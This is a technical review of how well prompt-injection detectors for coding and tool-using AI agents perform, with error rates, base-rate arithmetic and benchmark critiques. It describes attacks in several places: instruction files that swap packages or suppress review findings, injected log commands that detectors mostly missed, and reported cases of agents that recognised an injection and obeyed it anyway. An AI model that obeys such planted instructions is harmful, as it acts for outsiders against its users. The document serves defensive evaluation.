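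With 100 files in each group, small differences between detectors could easily be chance. The Wilson interval for the false-negative rate is 14% to 30% for PIShield and 13% to 29% for PromptArmor. Their intervals for the false-positive rate don't overlap (6% to 19% for PIShield and 25% to 44% for PromptArmor), so that difference is very unlikely to be chance.

### How many alarms are real

Half of the files in the test contained an attack, which made the detectors' alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in practice. Of PIShield's 90 alarms, 79 were real, a precision of 88%. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are malicious. For a base rate π,

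precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Suppose a website uses PIShield to scan 10,000 shared instruction files, and 1 in 100 is malicious. PIShield would catch 79 of the 100 malicious files and also flag 11% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 1,089. Only 79 of the 1,168 alarms, about 7%, would be real. That share could be as low as 4% or as high as 11% because of the uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone.

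| Detector | Precision in the test | If 1 file in 100 is malicious | If 1 file in 1,000 is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 92% | 10% | 1.1% |
| DataSentinel | 76% | 3% | 0.3% |
| PromptArmor | 70% | 2% | 0.2% |
| PIShield | 88% | 7% | 0.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 has the highest precision because it flags few harmless files, even though it misses nearly half of the attacks. Someone choosing a detector by precision alone would prefer it to PIShield, which catches far more attacks. If 1 in 100 files contained an attack, PIShield would have to flag no more than about 0.8% of harmless files for at least half of its alarms to be real. A test with 100 harmless files is too small to establish a rate that low. Even with no false alarms, the test would need about 480 harmless files to bring the upper limit of the Wilson interval down to 0.8%.

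Wang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that PromptArmor's false-positive rate makes it unusable and that PIShield's is too high for practical use. They are right about a website that scans thousands of files or a pipeline that stops at every alarm, but less clearly right about a developer who downloads one file. At PIShield's rate, that developer would face about a one in nine chance of a false alarm, and would then have to read the file before using it, which is sensible anyway.

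For issues and comments, the base rate is far lower than 1 in 100. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found about one attack per 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments, counting only text that GitHub does not display. Even at the low error rates reported in its own paper, PIShield would raise about 17,000 false alarms for each such attack it caught. The base rate would be higher for a project that attackers have targeted, or for one that scans only text from strangers that is about to reach an agent with credentials.

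### Whose purpose an instruction serves

A harmless instruction file, like a good bug report, contains instructions that the agent should follow. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute PromptArmor's false alarms to this. To separate the attack from the rest of the file, a detector would have to judge whose purpose each instruction serves.

The wording of a hidden instruction often doesn't show whether it is an attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* therefore classifies hidden text by its victim. An instruction to skip something is ordinary configuration when a project tells its own triage agent to skip an issue, but an attack when an outsider tells the same agent to skip a security check. The paper reports 2,281 hidden passages addressed to AI agents in issues, pull requests and comments, of which only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent. In about two thirds, projects were coordinating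 their own agents. Most of the others restricted what agents could do or told a team's AI reviewer which language, tone or format to use. A detector that flagged all of these passages and nothing else would have a precision below 2% for attacks.

An agent may recognise an attack and still obey it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues examined 87 programming tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out in Claude Code with an injected CLAUDE.md file. It recognised the attack and refused in 16 tasks. In three others it recognised the attack but obeyed, apparently because of the file's authority. In 22 tasks it restated the instruction as project policy and followed it.

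The attack succeeded in 27 of the 87 tasks, or 31%. In another 33, the agent tried to use the attacker's package, found that it was not installed and went back to the genuine one. The agent therefore initially followed the instruction in 60 tasks, and more than half of those attacks failed because the package was missing, not because they were detected.

### AlignSentinel: comparing an instruction with the task

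The detector in *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts text into three classes instead of the usual two: text whose instruction conflicts with the intended task, text whose instruction supports the task, and text without an instruction. Only a conflicting instruction counts as an attack. If a grammar tool tells a writing agent to use the active voice, for example, that instruction supports the task.

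AlignSentinel therefore needs both the text it is checking and the higher-priority instruction that defines the task. That instruction is the user's request when the text is a tool's output, and the system prompt when the text is a user's message. The detector gives both to an open language model and records the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The weights from the checked text to the instruction tend to be lower when the two conflict than when the text is harmless.

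A model has many attention heads, each of which computes its own weights. For a token i in the text and a token j in the task, AlignSentinel collects the weights from all H heads in all L layers into a vector z_ij with L × H numbers. The simpler version of the detector averages these vectors over all pairs of tokens:

z̄ = (1 / (|x| |s|)) Σ_i Σ_j z_ij

where |x| and |s| are the numbers of tokens in the text and the task. A small neural network then assigns the average to one of the three classes. Averaging can hide a short conflicting passage in a long text, so the other version first passes each z_ij through part of the network and averages afterwards. It made fewer errors in most tests.

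Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a benchmark with agents in eight fields, including coding. In each field they trained the detector on eight agents and tested it on two others. The table shows the error rates for coding, where the injected text was in the output of a tool.

| Detector | Injected outputs missed (FNR) | Harmless outputs flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 84% | 0% |
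| DataSentinel | 0% | 5% |
| AlignSentinel, averaging first | 0% | 1% |
| AlignSentinel, averaging afterwards | 0% | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2's result shows the effect of Meta's narrower definition. In the PIShield comparison by Zou and colleagues, the 2024 release of Prompt Guard flagged 40% of clean texts but missed only 9% of injected ones. The two comparisons use different data, but as one would expect, the narrower definition reduces false alarms and misses more attacks that don't openly reject earlier instructions.

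AlignSentinel's near-perfect results are partly due to the benchmark. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples, so they probably share features that real attacks lack. On the rule-following part of IHEval, a benchmark by other researchers, the better version missed 4% of conflicting messages and flagged 3% of harmless ones when it used Qwen3-8B. The simpler version missed 14% and flagged 8%. Those are still good results, and the better version made almost no errors on IHEval's tool outputs.

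The benchmark consists of users' messages and tool outputs, and the method would be harder to apply to instruction files. An instruction file has the operator's trust level, so there may be no higher instruction to compare it with except the agent's general system prompt. Comparing the file with the user's request doesn't settle whether it contains an injection either. If a user asks for a program that plots some data, a file that says which plotting package to use doesn't conflict with that request. Many companies maintain their own versions of public packages and would write such a rule for legitimate reasons.

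A detector cannot tell the attacker's package from a company's own without information from outside the text, such as who published the package and when. A check on the package could block this attack even if the detector passes the file. One such check is StepSecurity's rule against very new package versions. It would have stopped the unauthorised Cline release, but it would not catch an attacker who waited until the version was no longer new.

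### One attack at one position

The test of the five detectors covers only one type of attack, replacing a package. Instruction files in GitInject also told agents to reveal credentials or to leave a flaw out of a review. A request for a credential might be easier to recognise than a rule about packages, and an instruction to leave certain flaws to another team might be harder, but the 200 files provide no evidence on either.

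The attack text also always came at the beginning of the file. In a separate trial with one agent, Wang, Jiang and colleagues varied its position. The agent imported the attacker's package in 83% of tasks when the text was at the beginning, 74% when it was in the middle and 77% when it was at the end. Attackers could therefore use any of the three positions, but the researchers did not repeat the detector test for the middle or the end. A detector's miss rate could differ in those positions, particularly if it reads only part of a long file.

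The injected copies may also be less varied than their number suggests. In their main experiments, the researchers reused one attack text for several packages and changed only the package names. If they did the same here, the false-negative rates show how each detector handled a few attack texts inserted into 100 different files. The false-positive rates avoid this problem because the 100 harmless files are all different.

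The two classifiers with adjustable thresholds, Prompt Guard 2 and PIShield, used a threshold of 0.5. Another threshold might have suited instruction files better, and reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate would have made the comparison fairer. Meta recommends training Prompt Guard further on examples from the intended use, but the test measured the detectors as supplied, which is probably how most projects would use them.

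### Issues, logs and code changes

Agents also read software text other than instruction files, such as issues and comments. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* reports a trial of a simple detector for these, a list of 3,721 suspicious phrases. The researchers matched the list against a month of GitHub activity and excluded text by repository owners and AI review tools. Of the 123 remaining candidates, 116 were false alarms, a precision of about 6%.

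In 53 of the false alarms, the phrase was ordinary English. Another 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software meant to catch injections. Developers discuss prompt injection on GitHub far more often than they attempt it, so people trying to fix the problem are among the most likely to set off such a detector. The researchers give no false-negative rate for the trial, but they note that a phrase list also misses injections that are worded differently or written in other languages. They chose to look for hidden text instead.

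Logs are a harder case because they often contain recommendations that an agent should act on. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested several companies' detectors on 32 injected texts from cloud services, such as error reports and activity logs. Six of the 32 were output from build pipelines. Another ten texts contained ordinary errors and no attack.

| Detector | Injected log texts caught, of 32 |
|---|---|
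| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 1 |
| Google Cloud's Model Armor | 0 |
| Protect AI | 1 |

Microsoft's detector caught only one text, an application log with an unusually blatant injection, so both it and Google's detector missed all six samples of build output. Protect AI's classifier also flagged one of the ten harmless texts, but with so few, its false-positive rate could be anywhere between 2% and 40%. The paper's summary counts Amazon's guardrail among the detectors that failed, but according to the results table, that product does not inspect tool outputs, so it could not have detected any of the injections.

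The detectors flagged the same injected texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format. A command recommended in an error report looks like normal maintenance advice, much as a rule about packages looks normal in an instruction file. Shah wrote all the texts by hand, and six samples of build output are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. Still, a detector that could catch even a third of such log texts would be very unlikely to catch at most one of 32.

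The models that read the logs often identified more injections than the detectors did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified an injection in 115 of 160 trials and never ran the injected command as written, but it ran other dangerous commands in 31 trials, which Shah attributes to the log's contents. Claude Opus 4.6 identified an injection in 128 of 160 trials but ran the injected command in about 9% of trials. These agents had instructions to investigate and fix problems. When Shah told them only to report their findings, Sonnet never ran an injected command and Opus did in fewer than 1% of trials.

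A brief search found no comparable test of detectors on source code or pull request changes. GitHub's detection job checks such changes, but it has no published error rates. Error rates measured on ordinary prose are unlikely to hold for code, because code comments and test files can contain instructions to developers and, in security projects, quoted attacks.

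## Fifteen detectors tested on agents' tool outputs

A detector may have to screen tool outputs as well as instruction files. While an agent works, it mostly reads tool outputs, such as search results, file contents and messages confirming that an action succeeded. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on these outputs. One detector caught 95% of the attacks in one benchmark but only 2% in another, even though its threshold was set both times to flag 1% of harmless texts.

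All fifteen detectors are small, downloadable models with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They include Protect AI's classifier and Prompt Guard 2, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues had tried on instruction files, as well as several detectors released in 2026 for use with agents.

### Tool outputs with known labels

To count a detector's errors, a tester has to know which texts contain an attack. Running a real agent makes this hard, because the agent's model may choose different tool calls each time and may start following an injection halfway through. Liu therefore leaves the model out and uses benchmarks that already list the correct tool calls for each task.

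One of these is AgentDojo, which Isbarov and colleagues compared with live pipelines. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe 97 tasks in a simulated office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, such as paying a bill or counting a day's appointments. For each task, they recorded a sequence of tool calls that solves it, which also helps them place attacks where an agent will read them. Liu ran these calls in order and saved all 339 outputs in the form an agent would receive. The outputs were all harmless because the environment contained no attacks.

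Liu then inserted an attack text wherever an outsider could write, such as a calendar event's description, and repeated the calls. Liu labeled the outputs that changed as injected and the rest as harmless. Liu calls this method differential replay.

Liu first tried a simpler method, searching each output for the attack text. But AgentDojo presents its outputs in YAML, a format of labelled fields, and breaks long texts across lines, so the search missed every output that contained one of the attack texts and labelled it harmless. Any detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

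The second source of tool outputs is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether customer service agents at an online shop and an airline follow company policy while helping a simulated customer, so it contains no attacks. Its records are in JSON, another structured format. Liu replayed 675 tasks, more than the 165 that Yao and colleagues describe, and obtained 1,533 harmless outputs. To create injected outputs, Liu added attacks to the shop's product names, which a seller on a marketplace could write.

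These attacks came from *InjecAgent*, a benchmark that gives an agent a single tool output containing an injection. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) wrote its 62 attack instructions with GPT-4's help. Thirty are for doing direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, and 32 are for stealing personal data and emailing it to the attacker.

Liu also used BIPIA, a benchmark of documents rather than tool outputs, from *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023). It combines emails, web pages, tables, news articles and programming answers with 250 malicious instructions, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the text. Yi and colleagues wanted to test whether models would obey the instructions, but other researchers have since used the same texts to test detectors. Liu used the emails, tables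 and programming answers.

| Test set | Harmless texts | Injected texts | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo without attacks | 339 | none | none |
| AgentDojo, main set | 585 | 432 | Three of AgentDojo's attack texts |
| AgentDojo, second set | 975 | 720 | Five other AgentDojo attack texts |
| τ-bench | 1,533 | 584 | InjecAgent |
| BIPIA | 1,200 | 2,435 | BIPIA |

### False alarms and blocked tasks

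Liu assumes that the detector checks every tool output before the agent sees it. An alarm either removes the output or pauses the task until a person reviews it, so a single false alarm can prevent the user's whole task from being completed. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags at least one of its harmless outputs.

The table shows nine of the fifteen detectors at their default threshold of 0.5.

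| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
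| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The percentage of tasks blocked is higher than the percentage of outputs flagged because most tasks need several tool calls. The formula for an attacker's repeated tries applies here too, with the false-positive rate replacing the success rate and the number of outputs replacing the number of tries. With AgentDojo's average of 3.5 outputs per task, the formula predicts that Protect AI's classifier would block about 71% of tasks, close to the measured 69.1%. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged slightly more outputs, 31.9%, but blocked only 53.6% of tasks, so its false alarms must have been concentrated in fewer tasks.

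Coding agents may read dozens of files and command outputs in one job. By the same formula, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would block about 39% of harmless jobs with 50 outputs each.

The tool outputs that set off these alarms contained no instructions, unlike harmless instruction files. In one banking task, PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a tool's confirmation that it had updated the user's password. Debenedetti and colleagues had the same problem in 2024, when they used Protect AI's classifier to protect an agent and stopped the agent at every alarm. They reported that the classifier had "too many false positives" and that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

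A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary text poorly predicts its false alarm rate on tool outputs. Protect AI's classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails in Liu's test, and it had flagged only 3% of the harmless instruction files. Qualifire's detector, Sentinel, showed the opposite pattern, flagging 18.2% of a mixture of README files, emails and web pages but only 0.9% of the AgentDojo outputs and none of the τ-bench outputs.

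Even with no alarms in 339 outputs, the true alarm rate could be as high as about 1.1% by the Wilson interval, and many of those outputs resemble each other.

### Detection when false alarms are rare

Liu compares detection at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, setting the threshold separately for each detector and test set.

| Detector | AgentDojo, main set | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
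| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard flags 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks at its default threshold, but it also flags 20% of the harmless outputs in that set. Some of these harmless outputs score as high as the attacks, so raising the threshold enough to remove the false alarms also removes nearly all of the correct ones.

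PIGuard's AUROC on this set is 0.83, which does not reflect how few attacks it catches at the 1% setting. Protect AI's classifier has an AUROC of 0.82 and catches even fewer at that setting. On BIPIA its AUROC is 0.32, worse than chance, so it usually scores a harmless text higher than an injected one.

The best detectors may catch fewer attacks at their default thresholds than the table shows. Horizon-Labs and Prompt Guard 2 flag less than 1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs by default, so reaching 1% may require a lower threshold, which would catch at least as many attacks. Liu gives detection rates at the default threshold for only two detectors, PIGuard and Protect AI's classifier.

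### How far one ranking predicts another

A team that chooses the top detector in a published test is assuming that the ranking will hold for its own agent. Liu checks this assumption with Kendall's rank correlation coefficient. The calculation takes every possible pair of detectors and asks whether two tests put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in the opposite order, the coefficient is

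(C − D) / (C + D)

The rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It is 0 when the tests agree on the order of as many pairs as they disagree on. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs, and the table's counts come from the rates Liu reports.

| Rankings compared | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in the opposite order | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
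| Detection on BIPIA and on AgentDojo | 53 | 52 | 0.01 |
| Detection on AgentDojo and on τ-bench | 67 | 38 | 0.28 |
| False alarms on AgentDojo and on τ-bench | 83 | 15 | 0.67 |

In the last row, seven pairs are tied in at least one test, and the coefficient includes a small correction for them.

Knowing which of two detectors did better on BIPIA was no help in predicting which did better on AgentDojo. PIGuard, for example, came first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. The two agent benchmarks agreed somewhat better on detection, ranking about two-thirds of detector pairs in the same order. Their correlation coefficient was 0.28, but if the rankings were unrelated, a value at least that far from zero would occur about one time in six. Prismor and Sheltron account for much of the disagreement, since each did well on one agent benchmark and badly on the other.

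False alarms are more consistent. Ranked by false-positive rate, the detectors fall in a broadly similar order on AgentDojo and τ-bench, even though the two benchmarks have different developers, subjects and output formats. The correlation coefficient is 0.67, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rates themselves were less stable than the order. Prismor's rose from 6.5% on AgentDojo to 46.2% on τ-bench.

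Fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between the detection rankings. Three of them are versions of Protect AI's classifier and three are versions of Prompt Guard, so the fifteen are not independent products. The result still makes a single benchmark ranking a weak basis for choosing a detector. Measuring false alarms on an agent's own outputs is more useful and requires no attacks.

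### What PIGuard had already seen

PIGuard was a reasonable choice on the earlier evidence. Li and Liu (2024) introduced it in *InjecGuard*, under that older name, to reduce false alarms on harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore" or "cancel". To find these words, they gave their trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so any that the classifier flagged showed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch.

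After this training, PIGuard correctly classified 87.3% of 339 harmless sentences containing suspicious words, compared with 56.6% for Protect AI's classifier. But a password confirmation contains no suspicious words, so the training would not necessarily prevent PIGuard's false alarms on tool outputs.

The training may even have contributed to the classifier's false alarms, though nobody has tested this. To cover rare formats, Li and Liu added 435 generated examples, which they describe as injections in formats such as JSON, log files and configuration files. If the training data had few harmless texts in those formats, the classifier could have learned to treat the format as a sign of an attack.

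In 2025 Mozilla.ai compared open detectors in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and recommended PIGuard, which caught 96% of the attacks in BIPIA's emails and 94% of those in its tables. The harmless examples were prompts from a different collection, so the test did not measure how often PIGuard flags a harmless email or table. The published precision and true-positive rates also imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that it lets harmless prompts through.

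Liu searched the training data that PIGuard's developers published for exact copies of BIPIA's texts, and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including emails, tables and programming answers, some with attacks and some without. BIPIA's developers divide its attacks into a training half and a test half. In PIGuard's data, Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks from the training half, and none from the test half.

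PIGuard's developers therefore kept to the usual split between training and test data, and Liu's 95.1% score counts only attacks from the test half. Adding the training half raises it only to 97.9%. But both halves come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of document, and PIGuard's training data also includes 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails. The score shows that PIGuard can detect new attacks in a familiar kind of text, which is a less strict test than holding back a whole dataset from training.

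### Familiar attacks in unfamiliar text

PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but in short prompts instead of tool outputs. Liu compared detection of attacks that were and weren't in the training data, all placed in the same τ-bench product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other attacks. Training on an attack's exact wording gave no visible advantage when the surrounding text was new.

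The second figure is less certain, since it covers only nine attacks in what must be roughly 85 outputs. Such a small sample could hide a benefit of several percentage points, but not one as large as the gap between PIGuard's scores on BIPIA and AgentDojo.

Horizon-Labs, by contrast, had the highest detection rate on both agent benchmarks. Its developers have published the script that assembles its training data, and Liu examined five datasets in it that contain injections in documents and tool outputs. Liu found no exact copies of attacks from BIPIA or InjecAgent, and none of the characteristic phrases of AgentDojo's attacks. Liu concludes that a detector works on texts whose form resembles its training data, and that shared attack wording matters much less.

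The evidence for PIGuard is strong because the comparison of seen and unseen attacks keeps everything else the same, but the evidence for the other detectors is weaker. Horizon-Labs also uses a newer underlying model and reads up to 2,048 tokens at a time, while PIGuard reads 512 and ignores the rest. The token limit cannot explain the whole difference in their results, since Prismor also stops at 512 tokens and caught 72.2% of the AgentDojo attacks.

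The form of a detector's training data matters a great deal, but the wording of the attacks also matters. Prismor succeeded on AgentDojo's attacks even though its training data consists of prompts. Liu attributes this to the attacks' wording, which addresses the model openly and so resembles direct prompt injection. The wording probably helps Prompt Guard 2 as well, since Meta trained it to recognise explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. Sheltron was trained on agent inputs but caught only 20.1% of these attacks.

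Liu could audit only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, because the other developers do not publish enough for an audit. Wolf Defender's documentation reports a test on data derived from AgentDojo's attacks, so its 73.8% on AgentDojo warrants more caution than its 90.8% on τ-bench. Searching for exact copies also misses paraphrases, so the actual overlap may be higher than the search found.

Developers' own scores are hard to interpret without such an audit. The model card for Sheltron, sheltron-ai's *prompt-guard-68m*, reports an F1 score of 0.962 on a public collection of tests. F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate into one number, with a maximum of 1. The score depends on the threshold and on the proportion of attacks in the test, so a high F1 score and Sheltron's 20.1% on AgentDojo can both be correct.

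### Giving the detector the user's request

Most of these detectors see a tool output without knowing what the user asked for. Liu also tested two general-purpose models as judges that receive both. The prompt asks whether the output tries to make the assistant do something the user did not request, and the model must answer yes or no. Its score is

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each word as the start of its answer. Unlike PromptArmor's plain yes or no, this score allows a tester to choose a threshold.

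| Judge | AgentDojo, main set | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

These are detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. On AgentDojo's tool outputs, the judges did much better than PIGuard or Protect AI's classifier, without any special training. The Llama model's training data ends in December 2023, about six months before AgentDojo appeared, so the model cannot have memorised the benchmark. But both judges caught fewer attacks than Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, and need far more computing power per output.

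An injection could also take over the judge, but Liu did not test attacks aimed at it. The two models are much smaller than the ones that now run coding agents, so a larger judge might detect more than they did.

Giving the user's request to a small classifier worked less well. Sheltron can accept separate text marked as the user's goal, although its documentation does not describe this use. With the request added, Sheltron's AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. At the default threshold, it flagged 69.7% of harmless τ-bench outputs, up from 4.4%. Sheltron had probably not learned to use the request, which AlignSentinel was trained to do.

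### Attacks that ask for no suspicious action

Every attack in Liu's AgentDojo and τ-bench sets is an instruction to do something consequential, such as sending money or private data. BIPIA's attacks are more varied, and its developers sort them into five groups. Three groups contain text attacks, which are irrelevant to the user's task, change the answer to that task, or have a particular malicious aim, such as recommending fake antivirus software. The other two contain code attacks, which either gather information passively or actively change the system.

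Nearly all detectors missed most of the irrelevant injections, which ask the model to do a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them. The first version of Prompt Guard was next with 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

Detection rates for the other groups of attacks varied by detector. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that change an answer but only 16% of active code attacks. The Qwen judge caught 61% of active code attacks but only 1% of those that change an answer. The judge's gap is probably due in part to its prompt, which is about unrequested actions, because an attack can change an answer without causing one. Liu tried only one prompt, so a broader one might close the gap, possibly with more false alarms.

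These groups differ in importance for a pipeline. An attack that adds an unrelated, harmless task mostly wastes money, and Yi and colleagues found that such attacks also succeeded less often than attacks related to the user's task, particularly on GPT-4. An attack that changes the agent's answer can be much worse. The manipulated security review in GitInject was one such attack, and a judge that checks only for unrequested actions would probably miss it.

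### Markup, field names and labels

README files come closest to what an agent reads in a repository. Liu took about 2,500 passages from harmless READMEs on GitHub, and PIGuard wrongly flagged 24.6% of the passages. The flagged passages contained many HTML tables, links and badges (small images showing a project's status), but not an unusual number of instructions. When Liu removed the markup and kept the words, the false-positive rate fell to 5.6% for PIGuard and from 9.8% to 4.2% for Protect AI's classifier.

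Removing the field names from AgentDojo's YAML had a similar effect. PIGuard's false-positive rate in the main set dropped from 20.0% to 6.7%, and the detector still caught about 74% of the attacks at the default threshold.

Sheltron was sensitive to a label that the operator supplies with each text. Its false alarm rate on τ-bench outputs fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when Liu labeled them as tool results instead of using the general label "other". A project could make this change in one line, but the number of alarms might be the only sign that it had chosen the wrong label.

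None of these format changes made a weak detector strong. With the field names removed, PIGuard caught 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, up from 2.1%. Sheltron caught fewer AgentDojo attacks with the specific label (20.1%) than with the general one (30.3%). Changing the format mainly moved the scores up or down, so that fewer harmless texts crossed the default threshold.

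Stripping markup also carries a risk that the README test could not measure, because the READMEs contained no attacks. In the Copilot case, the hostile part of the issue was in text that GitHub does not display. If a project removes such text before running the detector but passes the original to the agent, the detector cannot find the attack. The agent should receive the same stripped text as the detector.

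### How firm the AgentDojo figures are

Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same harmless texts used in the test, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. A real project has to choose its threshold before it sees the texts it will screen, so its false-positive rate could be higher or lower than 1%.

The main AgentDojo set has 585 harmless outputs, which are those that stayed unchanged when Liu inserted each of the three attack texts, but the counts indicate that they are the same 195 outputs repeated three times. One false alarm among 195 outputs is a rate of 0.5%, and two are slightly more than 1%, so the threshold depends on the one or two harmless outputs with the highest scores. This can make the detection rate unstable, as with the Llama judge, whose 95% interval runs from 27% to 75%.

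Those 195 outputs, which contain no text from an outsider, are also easier than the rest, at least for PIGuard. It flagged 20% of them but 29.5% of all 339 harmless outputs, so it flagged about 42% of the other 144. An outsider can write in those 144, and Liu's main set includes them only after the attack has been added. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on the easier outputs could therefore give considerably more in use.

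This problem does not affect τ-bench, where Liu used every harmless output for comparison. It also matters less for Horizon-Labs and the smaller Prompt Guard 2, which flagged none of the 339 at their default threshold. The broad contrast between these detectors and PIGuard is therefore reliable, but small differences in the AgentDojo column mean little.

### From offices and shops to pipelines

All three benchmarks use fixed attack texts, so the detection rates are upper limits on how often a detector would catch an attacker who adapts to it. The false-positive rates do not depend on the attacker.

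Fixed attacks can also be unusually easy to spot. For example, an order to unlock a front door stands out in a product name. Liu used both of InjecAgent's settings, and in one of them every attack begins with the same blunt demand to ignore earlier instructions. Attacks on coding agents can blend in much better, as Shah's injected logs did. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender have no published results on such logs.

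None of Liu's tool outputs came from a software pipeline, and both agent benchmarks return tidy records from invented databases. The only text about software was in the README passages and BIPIA's programming answers. Liu used the original AgentDojo. A modified version in the US government's data catalogue, *agentdojo inspect*, would be a closer match to a pipeline because it adds a terminal in which an agent can run commands.

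Replaying only the correct tool calls also leaves out most error messages, because the recorded solutions mostly succeed. A real agent in a pipeline makes mistakes and then reads the resulting error messages, where the attacks by Fu and colleagues worked best.

Maintainers could use the same method on their own projects. They could collect the outputs an agent received while working on issues from trusted colleagues, run several detectors on them and count the jobs each would have blocked. The documentation for Jataayu, another small detector, similarly recommends setting the threshold on a sample of one's own harmless text. As with instruction files, the sample would need to contain several hundred different texts. To measure how well the detectors catch attacks, maintainers could then add attacks to the places where strangers can write, repeat the same tool calls in a test copy of the repository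 and compare the results.

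## Detectors tested on kinds of data they were not trained on

PIGuard did well on BIPIA, whose texts overlapped with its training data, and badly on AgentDojo. Developers can check for this weakness by leaving a whole dataset out of training and then testing on it. Fomin (2026) did this with 18 datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* and found that the usual test makes a classifier look much better than it is on unfamiliar data.

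### Random splits and left-out datasets

Researchers usually test a detector by pooling several datasets, shuffling the texts and setting some aside to score. Fomin used a common five-part version, in which the classifier trains on four parts, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every text has been scored. The classifier never trains on a text it is about to score, but it does train on thousands of others from the same source.

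In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the classifier trains on every dataset except one and then labels the texts in that one. Fomin's collection contains about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets contain attempts to extract the same password, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 rounds of testing. The last column of the table gives the share of texts in each dataset that the classifier labelled correctly when it had not trained on that dataset.

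| Kind of text | Datasets | Texts | Correct when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful content | AdvBench, HarmBench | 920 | 91%, 43% |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui | 3,244 | 79%, 56% |
| Indirect prompt injections | BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail-Inject | 26,052 | 63%, 99%, 71% |
| Attempts to extract a password | Mosscap with Gandalf | 10,114 | 79% |
| Various attacks and harmless prompts | Jayavibhav, Qualifire, SafeGuard, Deepset | 23,782 | 69%, 78%, 97%, 78% |
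| Harmless text | Enron, OpenOrca, Dolly, 10k Prompts, SoftAge | about 40,900 | 83%, 98%, 99.6%, 92%, 95% |

Like PIShield, the classifier applies logistic regression to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.996 with the random split and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. This means it scored a harmless text as more suspicious than a malicious one in about 1 pair in 250 in the first test and 1 in 11 in the second. With three other language models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

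Six datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison one dataset at a time:

| Dataset | Accuracy after training on the same source | Accuracy when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

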